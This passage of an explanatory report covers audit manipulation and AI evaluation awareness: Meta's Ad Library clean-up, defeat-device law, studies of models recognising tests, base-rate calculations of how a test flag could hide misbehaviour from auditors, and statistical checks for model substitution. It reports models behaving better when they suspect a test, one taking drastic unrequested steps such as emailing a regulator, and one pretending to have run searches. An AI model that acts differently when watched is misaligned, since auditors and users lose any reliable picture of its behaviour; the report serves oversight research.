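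Meta then extended the method to other countries and built keyword lists "to mimic what regulators may search for". It also set its systems to recheck any advertisement that appeared in a new Ad Library search, which gave it another chance to catch those the first check had missed.

Meta replied that removing scams was not misleading. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said staff deleted the advertisements from the platforms as well as the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

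The case is harder to classify than Volkswagen or Greyball because the scams Meta deleted were gone for everyone, whereas Volkswagen's cars polluted more again once they left the laboratory. Meta gained from the scams it had not looked for. Suppose there are 10,000 scam advertisements in a country, and the regulators' searches would find 400 of them. If staff delete those 400, the regulators will find none, although the number shown to users will have fallen by only 4 per cent.

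*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) presents the Ad Library as an example of audit manipulation, because Meta cleaned up what the regulators searched for instead of filtering scams systematically. That describes the documents fairly, but the cheating provider in the paper's mathematical model gives auditors false answers without changing its system, whereas Meta also slightly changed what users saw.

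Meta did remove scams, but the removals gave regulators a false impression if scams elsewhere on the platforms did not fall as fast. An independent auditor could settle this by randomly sampling the advertisements that Japanese users saw before and after the clean-up. If scams fell as steeply in that sample as in the regulators' searches, Meta's defence would hold. The drop in user reports is weaker evidence, because people report only the scams they notice, and Meta was running several other anti-scam measures at the time.

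An AI provider could do the same by correcting its system's answers to the exact questions in a published audit. Every user who asked those questions would benefit, but the next audit would be worthless if it reused the questions.

### What the law calls a defeat device

Vehicle law has a name for equipment like Volkswagen's. The current US definition, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, starts from an "auxiliary emission control device", which is any part or program that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls to suit. It becomes a defeat device if it makes those controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The definition has four exceptions:

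1. The official test cycles already include substantially the same conditions.
2. The vehicle needs the device to protect it against damage or accident.
3. The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
4. The device is only for emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance that must not lose power on the way to a patient.

Under this definition, a regulator does not have to prove that the device recognises a test or that anyone meant to deceive. EPA's *Defeat devices* (1996), an older rule for off-road engines, was closer to the everyday idea of cheating. It covered any design that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions" and then weakens the emission controls, although it also covered devices that weaken them in normal use without sensing a test.

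Under EPA's *Prohibition of defeat devices*, the manufacturer of a suspect vehicle must convince the agency that its design does not unnecessarily weaken the emission controls. It must explain its algorithms on request, including how they operate outside the official tests. This shifts much of the work from the regulator to the manufacturer, because the regulator can measure a car's exhaust but would find it hard to work out the software's purpose from the outside.

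The same rule shows how to look for cheating between two known tests. Cars have to meet carbon monoxide limits in a cold test and a warm one, so a manufacturer might neglect the temperatures in between. The EPA's guideline for those temperatures is a straight line between the limits at 25 °F and 68 °F. If the limits were 10 grams per mile at the cold end and 4 at the warm end, a car tested halfway between should emit no more than 7. The EPA may investigate a car above the line. If the car also exceeds the standard for the even colder 20 °F test, the EPA treats it as having a defeat device without investigating further.

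The European Union's Regulation 715/2007 defined a defeat device in nearly the same words, with exceptions for starting the engine, for conditions that the tests substantially include, and for protecting the engine and operating the vehicle safely. Manufacturers relied heavily on the protection exception until the EU's Court of Justice narrowed it. In 2020 the court ruled that preventing wear or clogging did not qualify. In 2022 it considered software that fully reduced emissions only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. It ruled that a device that would have to operate for most of the year could not qualify for the exception, even if it protected the engine. The EU has since adopted a successor law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, and the detailed rules issued under it (European Union, 2025) also cover "manipulation devices and manipulation strategies".

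### Could a similar ban work for AI?

Portland has already applied the idea to software. Its temporary rules of April 2015 banned ride-hailing companies from blocking city officials, two years before Greyball became public. The current rule, in the City of Portland's *Chapter Applies to All Companies, Drivers, and Vehicles*, prohibits companies from blocking enforcement staff or altering what those staff see in the app. A company that breaks it can lose its permit.

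An AI law could copy this rule for government inspectors, but most AI auditors are researchers, journalists or campaigners. A broader version would require a provider to treat an auditor like any other user who sends the same request from the same kind of account:

P(answer | request, account type, auditor) = P(answer | request, account type, ordinary user)

The account type includes the user's age group, country and subscription. The rule compares probabilities because an AI system can give two users different answers by chance.

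This wording allows many legitimate differences. A provider can give teenagers stricter protections than adults, as long as an auditor with a teenager's account gets the same protections as a real teenager. It can also follow each country's law on gambling or political advertising. It can try out a new model on 5 per cent of its accounts if it picks them at random, because auditors are then no more likely than anyone else to be chosen.

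Test traffic needs a more careful exception. Engineers send artificial requests to a system to see whether it can handle heavy use, and they have good reason to keep those requests separate from real ones, just as a shop keeps an inspector's scans out of its sales records. The separation becomes harmful when a provider presents results from a separate test system as evidence about the public one. The exception could therefore cover internal tests but exclude any results the provider publishes or gives to a regulator.

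The security exception is the most open to abuse. Auditors who ask about weapons or self-harm can look like attackers, and a provider may reasonably block an account that sends thousands of such requests. Uber gave much the same reason for blocking officials. A provider that relied on this exception could be required to record each block and the reason for it, and to lift the block once a regulator confirmed that the account belonged to an auditor.

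Even then, a provider could obey the equal-treatment rule and still mislead auditors by applying stricter safeguards to the type of account they mostly have. Suppose it applies a strict safety filter to every account in its first week. The system gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of risky requests with the filter and 5 per cent without it. If 90 per cent of auditors' accounts are new, but only 2 per cent of users' accounts are, auditors will see a failure rate of 1.4 per cent while users get 4.9 per cent. The provider has still obeyed the rule, because it treats an auditor's new account the same as a user's. It could also mislead auditors by applying a stricter filter only in the city where the regulator has its office.

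The vehicle definition deals with this better because it is based on how well the controls work in normal use, whoever is driving. An AI version would ban any component that makes a safeguard less effective in normal use than in an audit, unless the provider can justify the difference. In the example, the provider would have to explain why accounts need the filter for only a week. The Court of Justice's reasoning would help limit the acceptable justifications. Switching to a smaller model during a sudden surge in demand might be acceptable, but switching every evening would not be, because evenings are part of normal use.

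Such a ban needs something definite to measure. Emissions law has limits in grams per kilometre and a standard test, but the overall quality of an AI system's answers has no equivalent unit. A workable ban would have to specify which safeguards to check, such as how often the system gives a crisis hotline to someone who needs one, or whether it bills for the right number of tokens. A general duty to be "equally good" for auditors and users would lead to repeated disputes about what counts as good.

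It would also have trouble with a provider that followed Meta's example and repaired only the answers that auditors had checked. The law can hardly forbid a company from correcting a fault that others have pointed out. Regulators would have to test the safeguard with new questions, much as the EPA added driving patterns that carmakers had not seen.

A duty to explain the design would help most where the special treatment is in ordinary code, such as a list of tagged accounts or a rule that sends some requests to a better model. A regulator could read these, as Portland read Uber's records. The duty would help less if the model learned in training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because there may be no code to disclose. US vehicle law defines an "element of design" broadly, to include "the results of systems interaction" as well as software and hardware. With similar wording,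 a ban on special treatment by AI systems could cover behaviour that nobody at the provider wrote or knew about, though a regulator would still have to detect it.

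## AI models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to spot a test from its training text, which includes research papers, forum posts and news stories about how people test AI. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such writing in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. They trained three open models (models that anyone can download) on invented documents describing typical features of tests, such as moral dilemmas and answers that are easy to check.

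On one safety test, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 10 to 31 per cent for the first model and from 8 to 23 per cent for the second, but fell from 50 to 43 per cent for the third. The first model also refused 12 per cent of a set of harmless requests, up from 4.5 per cent, so general caution may explain some of the change.

Being able to recognise a test, saying so and acting differently because of it are separate, and a model can do one without the others. An auditor cares most about the change in behaviour, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

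### How well models can tell

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions for *EvalDetectBench*, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because a fixed set made some models look worse at recognising tests than they were.

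Each model's result is an AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones.

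These scores depend partly on which model wrote the replies in the transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations that each of the six had taken part in. Since all the conversations were real, which model wrote the replies should have made no difference, but it accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, so a study that took most of its real conversations from that model would make the judges look better at spotting tests than they are. The bias can change the models' ranking, and the range of 0.76 to 0.89 was calculated before the researchers corrected for it, so small gaps between models mean little.

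A model can also score well at detecting tests by recognising their format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The best scored 0.714 on a set of chat transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The researchers then used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, as some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked casual. Google's Gemma 2 9B, one of the better models, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. Training a model to follow instructions improved its detection more than making it larger did.

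### Recognising a test without saying so

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers search it for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". These remarks are a poor guide to what a model can recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5 per cent. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so a tester who counted only those remarks would have thought the newer model much less aware of tests.

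The UK AI Security Institute reports an earlier, milder case in which an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. Outside auditors have even less evidence, because providers of commercial models seldom show the models' full reasoning.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look there for signs that it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and found in each an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to a set of test prompts gave no sign of recognition, and the models were hardly more likely to remark on being tested when the signal was strong.

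A difference in a model's internal activity between two sets of prompts does not show that the model recognised any particular prompt as a test. To make recognition observable, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They tried to predict from the model's internal activity when the symbol would appear. None of their three types of method did consistently better than chance, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues.

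A model can also behave differently during tests even after its remarks about being tested are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models that researchers had trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every remark about testing that they could detect, a gap between tests and real use remained, of 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that a model can change its behaviour without mentioning the test, but not how common this is.

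### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers. When every prompt began with a note saying it was part of an evaluation, the bias shrank greatly in most models. This suggests that these models had not already been treating the prompts as tests, because the note would have made little difference if they had.

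Nayan and colleagues added several different notes to harmful requests. On average, 35 models complied with 18 per cent of the requests. They complied with 13 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and with 12 per cent when it said that the situation was real. If the models behaved well only for a grader, telling them that the situation was real should not have made them more careful. But real users rarely say that their situation is real, so that note may have looked like part of a test.

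A model that works out that it is in a test may react differently from one that is told so in a note. Researchers can study the effect of this recognition by weakening or strengthening it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing awareness of a test made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar but smaller result from Anthropic. When the company weakened the model's internal signs of recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse, became modestly more common.

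Anthropic's result may mean that the model behaves worse with real users than in tests. It may also mean that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users too. Deciding between these readings would require measuring how often the model suspects a test when a real person asks for something harmful.

The damping may also have side effects. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 units in the open model QwQ-32B that were linked to remarks about being tested. Holding these units at their normal level almost eliminated the remarks, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall in refusals, while about half occurred because the same units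 contribute directly to refusing. Damping recognition can therefore weaken refusals directly, so experiments that do this may exaggerate how much recognition matters.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found no sign that models behaved better when they recognised a test. He trained two small open models on subtly harmful advice and measured how far their answers to other questions shifted. If recognising a test had improved their behaviour, answers to the most test-like questions should have shifted least, but they shifted as much as the rest. Kaplan does not rule out an effect, since all his questions looked somewhat like tests.

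Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.8, which tended to reason about how its answers would be graded.

The effect may also depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look less safe or safer, so an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from a safety score.

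### A flag that is usually wrong

Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of tests as tests but also flags 20 per cent of real conversations by mistake. For a yes-or-no flag, this is an AUROC of 0.8, within the range that Li and colleagues found. Suppose also that one conversation in 1,000 is a test. In 100,000 conversations, the model would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
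| Tests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real conversations | 19,980 | 79,920 | 99,900 |

Only 80 of the 20,060 flagged conversations are tests, or about 0.4 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(test | flag) = (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.004

The flag is so often wrong because real conversations far outnumber tests. Before release, when perhaps half of a model's conversations are tests, the same flag would be right 80 per cent of the time.

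A model's test flag can hide bad behaviour from auditors even if 99.6 per cent of the conversations it flags are real. Suppose the model flags 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real conversations, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in the rest. Auditors will then see misbehaviour in 20 per cent of conversations, while users will see it in 80 per cent. This can happen without any plan, because a habit of taking more care over anything that resembles a test would have the same effect.

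An auditor would soon catch a model that misbehaved this often, since 14 independent tests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one failure. But if the model misbehaved in only one unflagged conversation in 1,000, users would encounter it once in 1,250 conversations and auditors once in 5,000. An auditor would then need about 15,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, compared with about 3,750 if it appeared as often in tests as it does for users.

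A model's ability to recognise tests is dangerous when it also recognises most real conversations as real. If it treated every conversation as a test, it would pass every test but also behave well with every user. A reader's comment on *a framework for eval awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point by separating a model's accuracy during tests from its accuracy during real use. A model that identifies tests well but often mistakes real use for a test cannot reliably tell when nobody is checking.

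In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked the company's GPT-5.2 model whether each transcript came from a test. It flagged between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. At these rates, if one conversation in 1,000 were a test, about 1.8 per cent of the flagged conversations would be tests.

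A model that behaved well whenever it raised this flag, and misbehaved otherwise, would pass nearly every ordinary test while missing about one in 19 real opportunities to misbehave. In a group where it flagged 98.9 per cent of the tests, an auditor would need about 270 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and no number would be enough in a group where it flagged them all. These figures measure how well GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked, not whether it checks for them while answering users or behaves differently when it finds one.

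### Making a test look like real use

An ordinary account can hide an auditor from the provider, but it does less to hide a test from the model, which normally sees only the text the app passes to it. If that text includes notes from earlier conversations, a history of nothing but safety questions could reveal the auditor. The experiments on realism described below did not use consumer accounts, so they do not show how much an ordinary history helps.

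Auditors can also make the task itself more realistic. In many safety tests, a second AI model plays the user and invents the files, emails and tool results that the tested model sees. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of the simulation and choose the most realistic version. They then showed the tested model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time.

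| Model tested | Standard audit judged more realistic | Improved audit judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The improved audits were harder to recognise, and the Claude models made fewer remarks about being tested. But all four models still picked the real transcript at least 74 per cent of the time. Running coding tests inside the software that programmers use raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9 to 21 per cent, but left the other models at 3 per cent or less. Some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to the tasks. Many of the real transcripts came from a public collection of conversations with much older models, and Li and colleagues found that the writer of the replies affects how test-like a transcript seems.

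In the more realistic audits, misbehaviour rose in three of the models and fell in GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the difference to the content of the audits. The standard audits often used blunt requests and dramatic situations, and GPT-5.5 tended to respond with drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits rarely created those situations and instead built up gradually to a harmful request within routine work. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with requests made this way. It is therefore unclear how much of the change came from the models being less aware of the test. The realistic audits also strayed further from what the auditors had set out to test.

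*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether models recognised a test depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Similarly, a good disguise does not help a mystery shopper who asks a bank for a product no customer would want.

Replaying real conversations avoids this problem because the requests come from actual users. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. A newer model then wrote the next reply. On each of three measures of test awareness, the replays came within a factor of 2.6 of real use, while ordinary tests were much further away. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in a safety test in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, compared with 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of conversations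 in two groups of safety tests. This is the best evidence so far that realism can greatly reduce how often models recognise a test, although it comes from a company studying its own models.

The replays also helped to predict how a new model would behave for users. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release, replays predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. On the types for which the researchers could compare the two methods, replays were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But GPT-5.4 misused its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between their test set-up and the live service.

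Replays also have weaknesses. The earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, and Li and colleagues found that regenerating up to nine of the latest messages did not remove traces of that model. OpenAI's replays each covered only one reply, so the method can miss problems that develop over a long exchange. Tasks in which the model searches files or runs programs are even harder to replay, because the tester has to recreate the tools' output. For coding work by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues supplied the original files and records of past tool results. Another model then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

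Few outside auditors have private records of recent conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. An auditor can use such a collection to compare several providers, though the conversations may have been in a model's training data.

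Like any sample that mirrors ordinary traffic, replays contain few of the rare and dangerous requests that safety auditors most want to test. An auditor can write extra tests on a dangerous subject, but the subject then becomes a clue that the conversation is a test. Suppose 10 per cent of tests concern a particular danger, but only one in 10,000 real conversations does. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, a person who raises that danger is as likely to be an auditor as a user, however natural the wording. The auditor could remove this clue by raising the subject only as often as users do, but would need about 10,000 test conversations, on average, to raise it once.

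## Comparing what auditors receive with what users receive

Audit results show only how the system treated the auditors, however well they disguised their accounts and questions. Good results could mean that everyone gets good answers, or that only auditors do. To find out which, an auditor also needs a record of what users received.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that a company can pass a fairness audit even when its real system would fail. The proof assumes that the company knows which queries come from the auditor and how the auditor will score the answers. The company answers honestly if its real system would pass, and otherwise works out a set of answers that would pass and sends those. The auditor sees a pass in both cases. Extra queries don't help, because the company can fake those answers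 too.

Results from an auditor who has been recognised can still prove that a fault exists. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to the auditor, the dose is dangerous whoever asked. But these results cannot show that users receive something worse than what the auditor received.

### Where a second set of results can come from

An auditor can run covert accounts alongside accounts that are openly its own and send both the same questions at the same time. If the provider identifies the covert accounts, though, both groups get special treatment and the comparison shows no difference. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment unless the auditor has good reason to think the covert accounts went undetected.

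Users can also donate their conversations, which include the long histories and odd requests that auditors find hard to invent. But donors choose what to hand over. Suppose 3 per cent of conversations go wrong, and users donate 10 per cent of the bad ones but only 2 per cent of the good ones. About 13 per cent of the donated conversations will then be bad. If 3 per cent of the auditor's own conversations go wrong, the auditor will seem to be getting special treatment, even though the system treats everyone alike. Donors may also remove private conversations about health or sex, where some of the worst failures could be. The auditor can reduce both problems by asking volunteers to record every conversation from an agreed date, before anyone knows how they will turn out.

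The provider's logs cover everyone, so a random sample from them avoids the bias of volunteers. But the provider extracts the data, and the auditor may have no way to check it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes two cases involving Meta. Scientists in its data-sharing programme, Social Science One, found inconsistencies in the data they received. A later study of Facebook's effect on political polarisation drew criticism because the recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. Neither discrepancy proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone, but both affected the evidence researchers had to rely on.

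Some platforms give researchers an official interface separate from the public one, and auditors can compare the two. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official and public interfaces during the 2024 European Parliament elections. The public interface shows what users get only if the platform doesn't recognise the auditor there too, so they suggest changing network addresses and imitating ordinary browsing. Portland similarly compared Uber inspections made through the app with those at the airport.

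### Comparing two failure rates

Once the auditor has two sets of results, the simplest test compares their failure rates. The number of trials it needs depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number in each group is roughly

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.960 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the test's power, at 80 per cent. If the system fails auditors 1 per cent of the time and users 3 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 770 independent trials in each group.

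| Failure rate for auditors | Failure rate for users | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 78,000 |

With 770 trials in each group, the auditor would expect about eight failures in the audit results and 23 in the users' results. If the audit results contained eight failures, the users' results would need at least 18 for the difference to be statistically significant.

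Audit queries are usually cheap and users' conversations are scarce, but extra queries cannot fully make up for a shortage of conversations. If users donate only 200 conversations, the auditor has only about a 56 per cent chance of telling a 1 per cent rate from a 3 per cent rate, even with unlimited audit queries.

Auditors and users may get different treatment even when a comparison finds no significant difference. With eight failures in each group of 770, the true failure rate could still be about one percentage point higher for users than for auditors. An auditor who reports "no difference" should state that margin, as Kaplan does when he measures changes in a model's behaviour.

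Two more of Kaplan's precautions apply here. He first ran a null test, comparing two samples from the same model to check that the measured difference was close to zero. An auditor can do the same with two groups of covert accounts before identifying anyone as an auditor. He also asked each of his own questions in six wordings but counted the six as one trial, since rewordings are not independent.

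Whoever grades the answers should not know which group each came from. A grader who is too strict or too lenient with both groups shifts both rates in the same direction, which distorts the comparison less than being too strict with only one group.

### Comparing whole answers

A failure rate reduces each answer to pass or fail, so it misses any difference that doesn't change the grade. Other tests compare the full text of the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind for checking whether companies that sell access to open models run them unaltered. A company can save money by running a compressed version of a model, which stores its numbers less precisely, or by substituting a smaller model.

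Their test collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. It counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position, then calculates a distance:

distance = average matches within group A + average matches within group B − 2 × average matches between the groups

Suppose answers are five tokens long. If pairs from the same group match in four positions on average, but pairs from different groups match in only two, the distance is 4 + 4 − 2 × 2 = 4. If pairs from different groups also match in four, the distance is zero. To test whether chance could explain a given distance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of those 1,000 distances are at least as large as the real one, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

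In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77 per cent chance of detecting a modified model. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints (the addresses through which companies serve a model) in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the original models. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A dishonest provider could spot repeated or unusual prompts and send only those to the real model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore sent each prompt only once and chose prompts that resembled ordinary use. For each prompt, they generated many answers on their own copy of the model, then ranked the service's answer among them by how predictable the wording was. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so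 a cluster of ranks at one end suggests a different model.

Providers can also substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a compressed model wrote a fifth of the answers, Gao's test did no better than chance.

### What the tests found in 2026

Some of the worst discrepancies appeared in services that resell access to leading models without the makers' permission. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested three in depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but the model each of the three resellers offered under that name answered only about 37 per cent correctly. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a test meant to identify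 a model from its answers to special prompts.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a gap in accuracy shows that the reseller's service differs from the original, but the cause could be a technical fault. They treat an identification test that points to a particular cheaper model as stronger evidence of substitution, though it is still probabilistic and doesn't establish the reseller's intent. They didn't contact the resellers during the audit, because the resellers might have changed their services in response.

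Other results from 2026 cast doubt on the early text tests. Honest providers often add their own instructions to a user's request, which changes the wording of the answers without changing the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran models with added instructions and found that Gao's test wrongly rejected the genuine model 67 per cent of the time and Zhu's 53 per cent. They proposed testing the model's choices instead. Their test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. Added instructions seldom changed those choices, so the test wrongly rejected the genuine model only 7 per cent of the time. It also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models they tried.

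*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that uses only the text of answers and allows for differences between honest providers. The auditor uses a copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer is. A provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together, so the test first corrects for that shift, then counts the answers that still stand out. Across 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In 13 of the 16 cases tested, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of catching a provider that used another model for 10 per cent of 200 requests. In one of the other three cases, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model running on its developer's own platform, the test never caught the substitution.

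When the researchers adjusted versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, neither could detect a 10 per cent substitution in the main comparisons. The earlier tests had counted harmless settings as evidence of substitution, so some of the 11 endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged may have been running the right model.

All these tests compare a service with a trusted reference, which can be the auditor's own copy of an open model or, for a reseller, the maker's API. Neither helps an outside auditor who suspects OpenAI or Google of giving its own users a weaker model than it gives auditors. That auditor can instead send the same prompts from recognised and covert accounts and run Gao's test on the two sets of answers. Since the test also detects harmless differences, such as those caused by a stored note about the user's preferred tone, a positive result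 is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that users get worse answers.

### Checking an audit interface against the public one

When a system makes yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can compare individual decisions from two sources. In their paper on imperfect sources, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues apply this to a company that answers a regulator through a special interface, where it may run a different model. The regulator checks that the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate is at least 80 per cent of the other group's.

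If a lender approves 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's rate is 50 per cent of the men's, and the lender fails a test that requires at least 80 per cent. To pass with false results, it has to show the regulator an approval rate of at least 48 per cent for women, which means changing about 26 per cent or more of its rejections of women into approvals.

Under the paper's theorem on hidden manipulation, a regulator with one source cannot detect manipulation at or above a certain rate. At lower rates, the company still fails the audit. The threshold depends on the required ratio, the acceptance rate of the favoured group and the margin of error in the regulator's sample. In an experiment with census data, a model predicted high incomes for women 24 per cent as often as for men. The simulated company could pass by changing 32 per cent of its negative predictions for women.

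If a company lies to the regulator, a second source exposes the lie because the company's answers no longer match what users receive. The two sources do not have to match perfectly even when the company is honest. In the researchers' example, the official interface states each job applicant's sex, while the public one shows only a name, so the auditor has to guess the applicant's sex. The auditor does need to know how often the matching goes wrong.

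If the matching goes wrong 6 per cent of the time, an auditor who checks 200 decisions in both sources should expect about 12 mismatches from an honest company, with a less than 5 per cent chance of seeing more than 18. If the company has changed 10 per cent of the decisions it shows the auditor, the expected number rises to about 30, and the auditor will nearly always see more than 18. In the census experiment, the guesses from names were 94.2 per cent accurate. The audit used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks and detected the 32 per cent manipulation 70 per cent of the time.

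The auditor must not take the matching error rate from the company. A company that had changed 10 per cent of its decisions could claim that matching goes wrong 15 per cent of the time, which would make 30 mismatches in 200 look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend estimating this rate from outside sources, such as a national census.

This method depends on matching individual decisions. A lender should give the same applicant the same decision in an audit as in ordinary use, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor usually has to compare rates or whole sets of answers instead.

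### Using answers the auditor already knows

An auditor who can't get a record of users' results may still know the correct answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) use that knowledge to catch a company that alters its answers to look fair. The auditor has a private set of cases with correct answers and sends only the cases to the company. If the company changes some answers to close a gap between two groups, it will probably get more of them wrong.

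For example, suppose a company's system normally gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. To look fair, the company changes 100 answers, 90 of which were right. This adds 90 errors and corrects 10, for a total of 180. An auditor who knows that honest systems make at most 120 errors will notice. But if the task is hard and honest systems can make up to 200, the auditor will miss the manipulation.
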